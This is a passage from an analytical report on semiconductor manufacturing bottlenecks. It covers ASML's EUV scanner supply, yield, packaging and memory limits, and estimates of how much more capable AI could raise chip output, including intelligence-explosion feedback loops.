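| 2027 | about 85 | planned increase of 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 | further 30% under study |

ASML (2026) announced the two increases in July with its second-quarter results, but said it was only investigating the one for 2028. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, reported both as firm. They also quoted ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying customers had already booked nearly all the EUV capacity through 2027.

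ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year, and now expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. It is looking for ways to increase output by more than the planned 30% in 2028, but Tom's Hardware reports no new target.

The capacity ASML adds each year grows faster than the number of machines it sells because the machines are also getting faster. The 44 sold in 2025 could together expose 9,680 wafers an hour, at 220 each. If ASML made 110 in 2028, each rated at 260, they could expose 28,600, nearly three times as many. The industry's total capacity grows much more slowly, though. If chipmakers had 300 machines in use, another 65 would be an increase of 22%.

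### Why the supply of scanners can stretch

In July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a few quarters earlier the company had taken about 22 weeks from starting a machine in the cleanroom to shipping it. ASML aims to cut that to 15 or 16 weeks. According to TNW, the company is shortening the test protocol, reorganising its cleanroom space and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks.

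If cleanroom space limits ASML's output, building scanners faster would raise it, because each scanner occupies that space until it ships. By Little's law, making 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each means having 27 or 28 in progress. The same space could produce about 92 a year if each machine took 15.5 weeks. On this arithmetic, faster building alone could cover the increase planned for 2027, provided parts arrive in time. The 22-week figure is older than the 65-machine figure, so the 65 may already include some of the gain.

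Shortening a test protocol is mostly a statistical problem. If 200 machines in a row have passed a test, ASML can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of machines would fail it. Whether to drop the test then depends on how much a missed fault would cost and whether a later test would catch it. An AI system with access to the full test records could make this assessment for thousands of tests. Faults missed because a test was dropped may turn up in the customer's fab, where they are more expensive. Dassen says ASML can reduce testing and still maintain quality. He also says customers are open to it, which is believable when they are so short of machines.

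ASML is reorganising its cleanrooms to use research and development space for production, which could delay later models of its machines.

According to its annual report, ASML already uses AI to work out the best sequence of production phases and to help its engineers diagnose machines in customers' fabs. The report includes no figure for the effect.

Suppliers may be the harder limit. Dolphin Research reports that suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, had invested in advance for about 90 low-NA machines a year. That covers the 85 planned for 2027 but not 110. Jacobs (2026) notes in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that one missing component can stall final assembly, and that labour is short in the Netherlands. Software can warn of a missing part earlier or help a supplier find its own bottleneck, but if the supplier needs another polishing machine or a larger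 building, it still has to be built.

### More light, and ways to need fewer passes

A stronger light source would raise throughput without more scanners. According to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, compared with 600 watts today, and one of its executives said customers could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, later said 2031, and the roadmap in Tom's Hardware shows the low-NA model with that speed in 2032–2033.

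A 1,000-watt light source alone probably won't raise output from 220 to 330 wafers an hour. At 220 an hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds. If exposure takes half of that, the brighter source would cut the total to 13.1 seconds, or 275 wafers an hour. To reach 330, the machine would also have to move and align wafers faster, unless exposure takes up over 80% of the time. Most of this work is hardware development. AI could help with the design and with control software, but ASML would still have to build the machines and test them over long periods.

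High-NA machines can reduce the number of exposures a layer needs. On a layer that needs two low-NA exposures, an NXE:3800E finishes at most 115 wafers an hour. ASML rates its high-NA EXE:5200B at 175, so if one exposure is enough, it does the work of about one and a half low-NA machines on that layer. It doesn't help on layers that already need only one exposure, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC doesn't plan to use high-NA until 2030 or 2031.

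A fab could also use older scanners that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and make a fine pattern in several rounds. At the 7 nm generation, this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. China's SMIC has made 7 nm chips this way, but the wafers take much longer to make and there are doubts about the yield. So the EUV shortage doesn't strictly cap the output of advanced chips, but working around it requires many more DUV, deposition and etching tools. ASML has said that demand for its most advanced DUV machines will exceed its planned output.

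### The building and its cost

A fab can install more scanners only if it has room and power for them. Jacobs lists both among the limits outside ASML's control.

TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It was TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States, so it probably took longer than one in Taiwan would have. In 2024, TSMC said its investment in three fabs on the site would total more than $65 billion, or roughly $22 billion each. Even 20 EUV scanners, at $180 million each, would account for only about a sixth of the cost of one fab.

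Money currently seems to be a weaker limit than time. Some of ASML's customers want to place orders for delivery in 2029 and 2030, which suggests that the largest chipmakers can pay for more scanners than they can get. This could change quickly if demand for AI chips fell, because a company that starts building today has to guess demand three years ahead.

High construction costs make extra output from existing fabs very valuable. If the reference factory cost $8 billion, an invented but plausible amount, raising yield from 0.45 to 0.50 would be worth about as much as a $900 million expansion, since both would add 11% to output. Because it doesn't require a new building, better yield is also one of the few ways to get more chips during the years it takes to build new fabs.

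Faster engineering can shorten a construction project by only a limited amount. If a project takes 6 months for design and planning, 24 for construction and 6 for installing and qualifying tools, doing the design and planning ten times faster would bring production forward by 5.4 months, or 15% of the total. For the reference factory, that is a one-time gain of nearly 1.5 million good dies. The saving would be smaller if construction started before the plans were complete, as it often does. AI could also reduce delays during construction by catching errors in the plans, but it can't make concrete set faster, and permits and grid connections depend on other people.

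### Virtual copies of fabs

A digital twin, or virtual copy, of a fab usually combines a three-dimensional model of the building with data on its tools, pipes, cables and transport tracks. Planners can use it to check whether a pipe runs through the space a technician needs to open a chamber. If the twin also simulates the flow of wafers, they can compare the output of different layouts before moving any machines. SK hynix uses digital twins to plan layouts. According to NVIDIA's announcement, TSMC is exploring them with FabTwin.

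The most direct benefit of a digital copy of a fab is avoiding layout mistakes that are expensive to correct once the tools are in place. Engineers may also be able to use the copy to find ways to fit more tools into an existing cleanroom, which could raise output permanently. But rearranging a working fab means stopping tools, moving them and qualifying them again, so a better layout has to raise output enough to make up for several weeks of lost production.

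A virtual copy's forecasts are also only as accurate as its assumptions about the tools. If planners assume that the bottleneck tools will work 85% of the time and they work only 80%, a fab designed for 10,000 wafers a month will finish about 9,400. Data from working fabs can correct these assumptions for familiar tools. For a new model such as the NXE:3800F, planners must rely on the supplier's figures until the first machines have run for some months.

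### Memory and packaging

More good dies don't always mean more finished AI processors. A typical one combines a large logic chip with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a packaging plant mounts close together so that data can move quickly between them. The scarcest of these inputs sets the output:

**finished processors = the smallest of: logic chips, memory stacks ÷ stacks per processor, packaging capacity**

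(The formula leaves out losses during packaging.)

If each processor needs eight memory stacks, the reference factory's 270,000 good dies a month require 2.16 million stacks. With only 2 million available, the packaging plant can complete 250,000 processors a month. Raising the logic factory's yield to 0.50 would then add 30,000 good dies a month but would not increase the number of finished processors, because there would be no memory stacks for the extra dies.

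Many memory makers told ASML in early 2026 that they had sold out for the rest of the year and expected the memory shortage to continue beyond it, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Memory makers also compete with logic makers for scanners. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its memory-related sales to rise by about 75% in 2026. More scanners for memory could mean fewer for logic, but might still increase the number of finished processors when memory supply is the limit.

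AI can help with the same jobs in memory factories as in logic factories, and small improvements matter more when chips are stacked. If a stack has 12 layers and each has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 88.6% of stacks work. Raising each layer's chance to 99.5% increases the share of working stacks to 94.2%, which is about 6% more working stacks from the same memory chips.

Packaging has its own machines and queues. In 2025, ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, which it claims is up to four times as productive as existing equipment. A faster scanner speeds up a packaging line only if lithography is its bottleneck. Failures at this stage are expensive because each one wastes a good logic die and eight good memory stacks. If the packaging plant had enough memory for all 270,000 dies, ruining 5% of the assemblies would lose 13,500 processors a month. Cutting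 the loss to 2% would save 8,100 of them without making more wafers.

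## How much a far more capable AI system could add to chip output

People who work on AI safety care about chip output because developers need chips to train models and run copies of them. If those copies help fabs make more chips, AI could speed up its own growth, perhaps too quickly for anyone to test new systems properly or agree on rules for them. Growth that has to wait for new factories would leave much more time for this work than growth that needs only better software.

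*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress in two steps. Human labour and AI together improve algorithms. Better algorithms and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) then raise AI's capabilities. Extra chips contribute at the second step by adding training compute. The rate at which factories add chips limits the pace of progress if better algorithms can't keep it accelerating without more training compute, and matters less if they can.

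### Three feedback loops

An "intelligence explosion" is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's capabilities. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could drive one.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, data and training methods | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
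| Chip technology | designs better chips and better ways to make them | many months to change factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | builds and runs more factories, with robots | years to build a fab | 80% | 10⁵ |

The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) before reaching physical limits. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough, and the odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

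A loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles the result, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. Chip production is the slowest loop to start, but Forethought considers it the most likely to keep accelerating because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories and robots.

The fab engineering that AI could take over falls between the two chip loops. Raising yield produces more chips without new chip designs, robots or buildings. Its delay also falls between those of the two loops. A wafer started today spends 16 weeks in the reference factory and up to 6 more in packaging and testing. Training a model on the finished chips then takes about three months, for a total of up to about eight months. If the extra chips depend on a new EUV scanner, delivery and installation add another 16 months or more.

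### What the reference factory could gain

Suppose a far more capable system halves the reference factory's defect density, which raises yield from 0.45 to 0.67. It also schedules lots so well that the bottleneck tool can run at 95% utilisation instead of 90% without longer queues. Output then rises by a factor of

**(0.67 ÷ 0.45) × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.57**

The factory now finishes about 10,560 wafers a month and makes 424,000 good dies from them, 57% more than the original 270,000.

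This is a favourable case, because the chip is large and the process is young. Halving defect density and raising utilisation by 5 percentage points would add much less output for smaller chips made on more mature processes.

| Factory's product | Sellable share before and after | Gain from yield | Gain with utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² chip, young process | 0.45 → 0.67 | 49% | 57% |
| 8 cm² chip, cleaner process | 0.67 → 0.82 | 22% | 29% |
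| 8 cm² chip, young process, sold with up to 2 of 12 blocks switched off | 0.80 → 0.90 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 cm² chip, mature process | 0.90 → 0.95 | 5% | 11% |

The row with switched-off blocks may best match how companies sell large AI processors, so 19% is a better guide than 57% for those products.

These gains do not compound. Halving the reference factory's defect density four times in a row raises output by 49%, then 22%, 11% and 5%. With 100% yield and a bottleneck tool that never stopped, the factory would make 667,000 good dies a month, about 2.5 times its original output. No fab can reach that figure, and no AI system, however capable, could exceed it without changing the machines, the route or the chip.

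Using a tool more raises a factory's output only if that tool is the bottleneck. If the extra utilisation came at etching tools with spare capacity, output would rise only by the 49% from higher yield. A shortage of memory stacks could limit the output of finished processors even further.

Engineers would have raised the yield without the new system, but more slowly. At Intel's claimed pace, they would make the same gain in about six months. An AI system that made that gain on the first day, which the 16-week cycle time rules out, would add roughly 480,000 good dies over those six months. That is about 4% of what the factory would make in two and a half years. Yields start low again with each new process, so the extra output would recur, but it wouldn't grow. AI would add more if it raised yields to a level that engineers would never have reached.

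Even a 57% increase is modest relative to AI progress as a whole. Forethought estimated in 2025 that effective training compute was doubling about every three months, and at that rate a 57% increase is about two months of progress. This comparison somewhat understates the increase's importance, because companies achieved part of the recent growth by using a growing share of their chips for training, and that share can't exceed 100%.

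### A Samsung engineer's estimate

Estimates for the whole industry are rare. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* (2026), by John Coleman, who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, assumes that AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Coleman thinks this would raise annual growth in capacity for chips at 7 nm and below from the 14% that SEMI projects to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, he expects growth of 8.4–9.1% instead of 7%.

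Coleman describes this as an increase of 20–30%, which refers to the growth rate, not the number of chips. After three years, advanced capacity would be 59–65% above its starting level instead of 48%. That is about 8–11% more capacity than without the AI, or what the industry adds in seven to ten months of ordinary growth.

Coleman had previewed the post on the forum LessWrong, in *John Coleman's Shortform*, by February 2026, so he made the estimate before ASML announced its expansion plans in July. He gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one passage and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is roughly right, and the error doesn't change his estimate because he doesn't calculate growth from the number of machines. He calls the 20–30% "ultimately a guess", based on his experience and on published building times.

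Coleman's construction figures allow a partial check of his range. He says a fab takes 18 to 38 months to build and thinks AI could save 3 to 6 of them. If every new fab opened that much sooner, capacity at any later date would be 3–7% higher. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates a saving of two months from AI-made construction schedules, which would add about 2%. Raising the working time of bottleneck tools from 80% to 84%, as in the earlier examples, would add 5% in existing fabs. With Coleman's construction figures, the two gains total 8–12%, very close to his range.

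That makes the estimate look reasonable, but it also suggests treating it as a one-time gain. Opening fabs earlier and running tools longer each raise capacity once, and growth would then return to 14% a year. If growth stayed at 16.8–18.2% for ten years, capacity would end up 27–44% higher than at 14%. Sustaining that would require a continuing source of faster growth, such as more production machines every year.

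The estimate probably also leaves out much of the benefit from yield. Coleman lists yield among the areas where AI could help most, but he expresses his result as growth in capacity. SEMI counts capacity in wafers, and better yield adds good chips without adding wafers. If the industry produced 8–11% more wafers at a higher yield, its output of good chips would grow by more than 8–11%.

The baseline growth rate is at least as uncertain as the effect of AI. In the earlier example, one year of ASML's output increased the number of EUV scanners in use by 22%. If capacity grew at that rate for three years, the industry would end up with 23% more capacity than if it grew at 14% a year. That is about twice the difference that Coleman expects from AI. More patterning per wafer would use up some of the extra capacity, but the supply of machines could easily matter more than the quality of the engineering.

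Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody does this kind of analysis carefully. It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. Coleman does most of this, but his final step relies on judgement. A better estimate would model scanners, optics, buildings, yield and memory year by year, but chipmakers keep much of the necessary data secret.

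### Better chips from the same wafers

A fab can also add computing power by making better chips on the same number of wafers. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports that people interviewed about chip design thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as a human could raise computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times within a year. A perfect design might raise it by 10 to 100 times or more.

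Even the lowest of these figures is close to the 57% gain in the reference factory. A better design also helps mature fabs, which have little yield left to recover. The two gains multiply, so a factory that made 57% more dies, each with 1.5 times the computing power, would supply about 2.4 times as much in total.

These are guesses from interviews, presented in a rough research note by Forethought. Computation per dollar rises every year anyway, so only part of the improvement would be due to AI. It can also rise because chips get cheaper, which doesn't add computing power to a wafer. Wang finds that tests of AI design agents between 2023 and 2026 show progress in producing, repairing and checking designs, but have not established that the agents can deliver working chips. A better design also improves only new chips, whereas better software can run on all the existing ones.

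The historical record gives this argument some support. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an 18-fold rise in semiconductor investment between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Most of the growth in computing power therefore came from better chips rather than from spending more on the same ones. But many of those improvements relied on new production machines as well as new designs, so the record doesn't show how much new designs alone could increase computing power.

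Fabs can also switch existing capacity from other products to AI chips. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the industry was making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and fabs can easily change to a new chip design. This helps explain how the number of AI chips can double roughly every year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, while advanced capacity grows by only 14%.

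Switching wafers to AI chips can't continue for long. If AI chips take up 10% of advanced wafers today and their number doubles every year, with no change in yield or chip size, they would need every advanced wafer in about 4.1 years. Capacity growth at Coleman's faster rates would delay that by only two or three months. A 49% gain in yield across all AI chips would delay it by roughly eight and a half months.

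### Better machines

AI could also help ASML and other equipment makers design faster machines. Forethought counts this as chip technology, but notes that chipmakers have to wait for the new machines and install them before they benefit. The gains therefore take much longer to arrive than those from a new chip design.

Suppose the industry has 300 scanners that each expose 220 wafers an hour, and AI brings the planned 330-wafer machine forward to next year. If ASML ships 85 of these that year instead of 85 machines rated at 260, total capacity at the end of the year would be about 7% higher. The advantage would grow as more of the new machines arrived. Upgrading existing scanners would have a faster effect, but ASML's latest such upgrade added less than 5%.

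Coleman says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML could make 110 in 2028, which is well short of that. Those 110 would do the work of about 124 current machines because the newest model is faster. Still, going from 44 low-NA machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would mean average growth of 36% a year, and strong demand alone was enough to make ASML consider it.

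In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Dylan Patel said he expects ASML to be the biggest constraint on AI computing by 2030. If he's right, making better use of each ASML scanner will become more valuable.

### Robots and a larger economy

People disagree about robots partly because they have different tasks in mind. Coleman expects robots working inside a fab to raise production by perhaps less than 1%. Advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and a humanoid robot that fitted the wrong seal could do expensive damage. Technicians are scarce, and 39% of technician jobs may be vacant by 2030, according to an industry forecast. But Coleman points out that entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks. Better teaching could therefore relieve the shortage sooner than a new robot industry could.

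Forethought and 80,000 Hours imagine robots that also mine materials, make parts, construct buildings and produce more robots. In that scenario, the effect on chip output depends on whether robots can reproduce the whole supply chain, including the optics factories that limit ASML, and not on the savings from replacing a fab technician. Even if 99% of the supply chain were automated, production would still be limited by how fast people could do the remaining 1%.

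80,000 Hours also describes a financial feedback loop. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or more, its owner has good reason to buy more chips, and chipmakers can spend the revenue on new fabs. Extra money can't buy many more EUV scanners right away, because ASML has almost no capacity left to sell before 2028, but it gives ASML and its suppliers a reason to expand.

According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI's economic models give growth of about 30% a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. If advanced chip capacity grew at that rate instead of 14%, it would be 48% higher after three years than it would otherwise have been, and 3.7 times as high after ten. This effect is much bigger than Coleman's, but it assumes robots that can replace human workers throughout the economy. 80,000 Hours thinks the hardware loops may take 5 to 20 years, so even if it is right,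 the effect could be small in the next two or three years.

The long delays could shrink sooner if, as Forethought suggests, a large jump in software came first and produced AI that finds quicker ways to build factories. Coleman's estimate excludes this by fixing the AI's ability at ten times human speed. He would reconsider if AI could predict yield accurately without real wafers, replace EUV with a different way of printing fine patterns, or make concrete reach full strength in hours. Nothing in physics obviously forbids these advances, but none of the systems tested in fabs so far comes close to achieving them.

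### Fabs that can't buy the machines

A fab that can't buy more machines can raise output only by getting more from those it has. Chinese fabs face this problem because export controls prevent them from buying EUV scanners. Deloitte describes controls on many kinds of production equipment, components and materials, and warns that optics and masks may be restricted too. It predicted that production below 5 nm would keep accelerating in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea through 2026.

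SMIC's 7 nm chips are the best public evidence that a fab can partly get around export controls by using older DUV machines. Without a reliable public yield figure, it is impossible to calculate how many more chips AI could get from SMIC's fabs, but small improvements would probably raise output more there because the DUV process takes more steps.

If each patterning step leaves 99% of dies undamaged, 71% survive the 34 steps of a 7 nm DUV route and 91% survive the 9 steps of an EUV one. Raising that 99% to 99.5% increases the number of surviving dies by 19% on the DUV route and by 5% on the EUV route. Real steps differ in difficulty and their faults aren't fully independent, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

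For a restricted fab like the reference factory, halving defect density would add about as much output as three years of growth at 14%.

A far more capable AI system wouldn't cancel the effect of export controls, because the gain happens once and rivals can use AI too. Suppose a restricted fab increases output by 49% through better yield, while an unrestricted company with a mature process gains 11% and keeps growing by 14% a year. The unrestricted company's total gain overtakes the restricted fab's after a little over two years. The unrestricted company also gets more wafers to learn from as it grows.

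Controls on parts, materials and inspection tools could reduce the gain further. Software can detect that a pump is about to fail, but the fab still needs a replacement. However, a fab that can't easily replace parts has more reason to predict failures and make each part last.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if advanced AI arrives soon, policies to build more fabs will come too late to matter. After a discussion with readers, its author added that export controls on chips probably do matter. The difference makes sense because a control can take effect within months, while a fab takes years to build. Forethought expects China to be well placed over a longer period if AI progress comes to depend on building factories quickly, because China has a strong industrial base.

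### Rating each bottleneck

Chipmakers already use AI most for tasks that don't require it to change a process on its own. According to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward*, a report on a 2026 lithography conference, industry leaders are putting AI-based process control at the centre of chip production.

The table rates possible further gains for a young, leading-edge fab like the reference factory. A small gain is less than 2% more good dies a month, a moderate one is 2–10%, and a large one is more than 10%. A one-time gain brings production forward without raising the monthly rate. The ratings are judgements based on the worked examples and published results. The gains overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

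| Bottleneck | Present use of AI | Possible further gain | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Wide: large chipmakers classify defects automatically | Small, mostly from noticing bad machines sooner | The signal a microscope can collect in the time available |
| Tracing lost yield | Wide for statistical analysis; LLM agents are in trials | Large for big chips on a young process, small for mature ones | Trial wafers, which take 16 weeks for a full route |
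| Keeping equipment on target | Wide: controllers adjust recipes, and some use predicted measurements | Moderate, from fewer and shorter breakdowns | Physical repairs and faults that sensors miss |
| Developing recipes | Limited: most published tests use simulators or laboratory tools | One-time, weeks off a launch; sometimes better yield too | Experiments on real wafers |
| Computing masks | Wide for GPU computing, narrower for neural networks | Small to moderate, if better masks raise yield or allow a lower dose | Random arrival of photons |
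| Scheduling wafers | Some fabs use optimisers; reinforcement learning is mostly in simulation | Small to moderate, less where experts have tuned the rules | Full use of the bottleneck tool |
| Approving changes | Little: software adjusts recipes only within approved limits | One-time, about a tenth off the approval time, or more if customers agree faster | Trial wafers, reliability tests and customers' consent |
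| Process time | Indirect, through scheduling | Faster learning, with cycles of 6 weeks instead of 20 if trial lots never wait | Chemistry and handling |
| Supply of EUV scanners | Some: ASML uses AI to plan production and diagnose faults | Moderate, over several years | Optics, other parts and cleanroom space |
| Building fabs | Early: chipmakers plan layouts with virtual copies | One-time, 2 to 6 months sooner | Construction, permits and power |
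| Memory and packaging | Wide in memory fabs | Moderate where one of them is the scarcest input | The next scarcest input |
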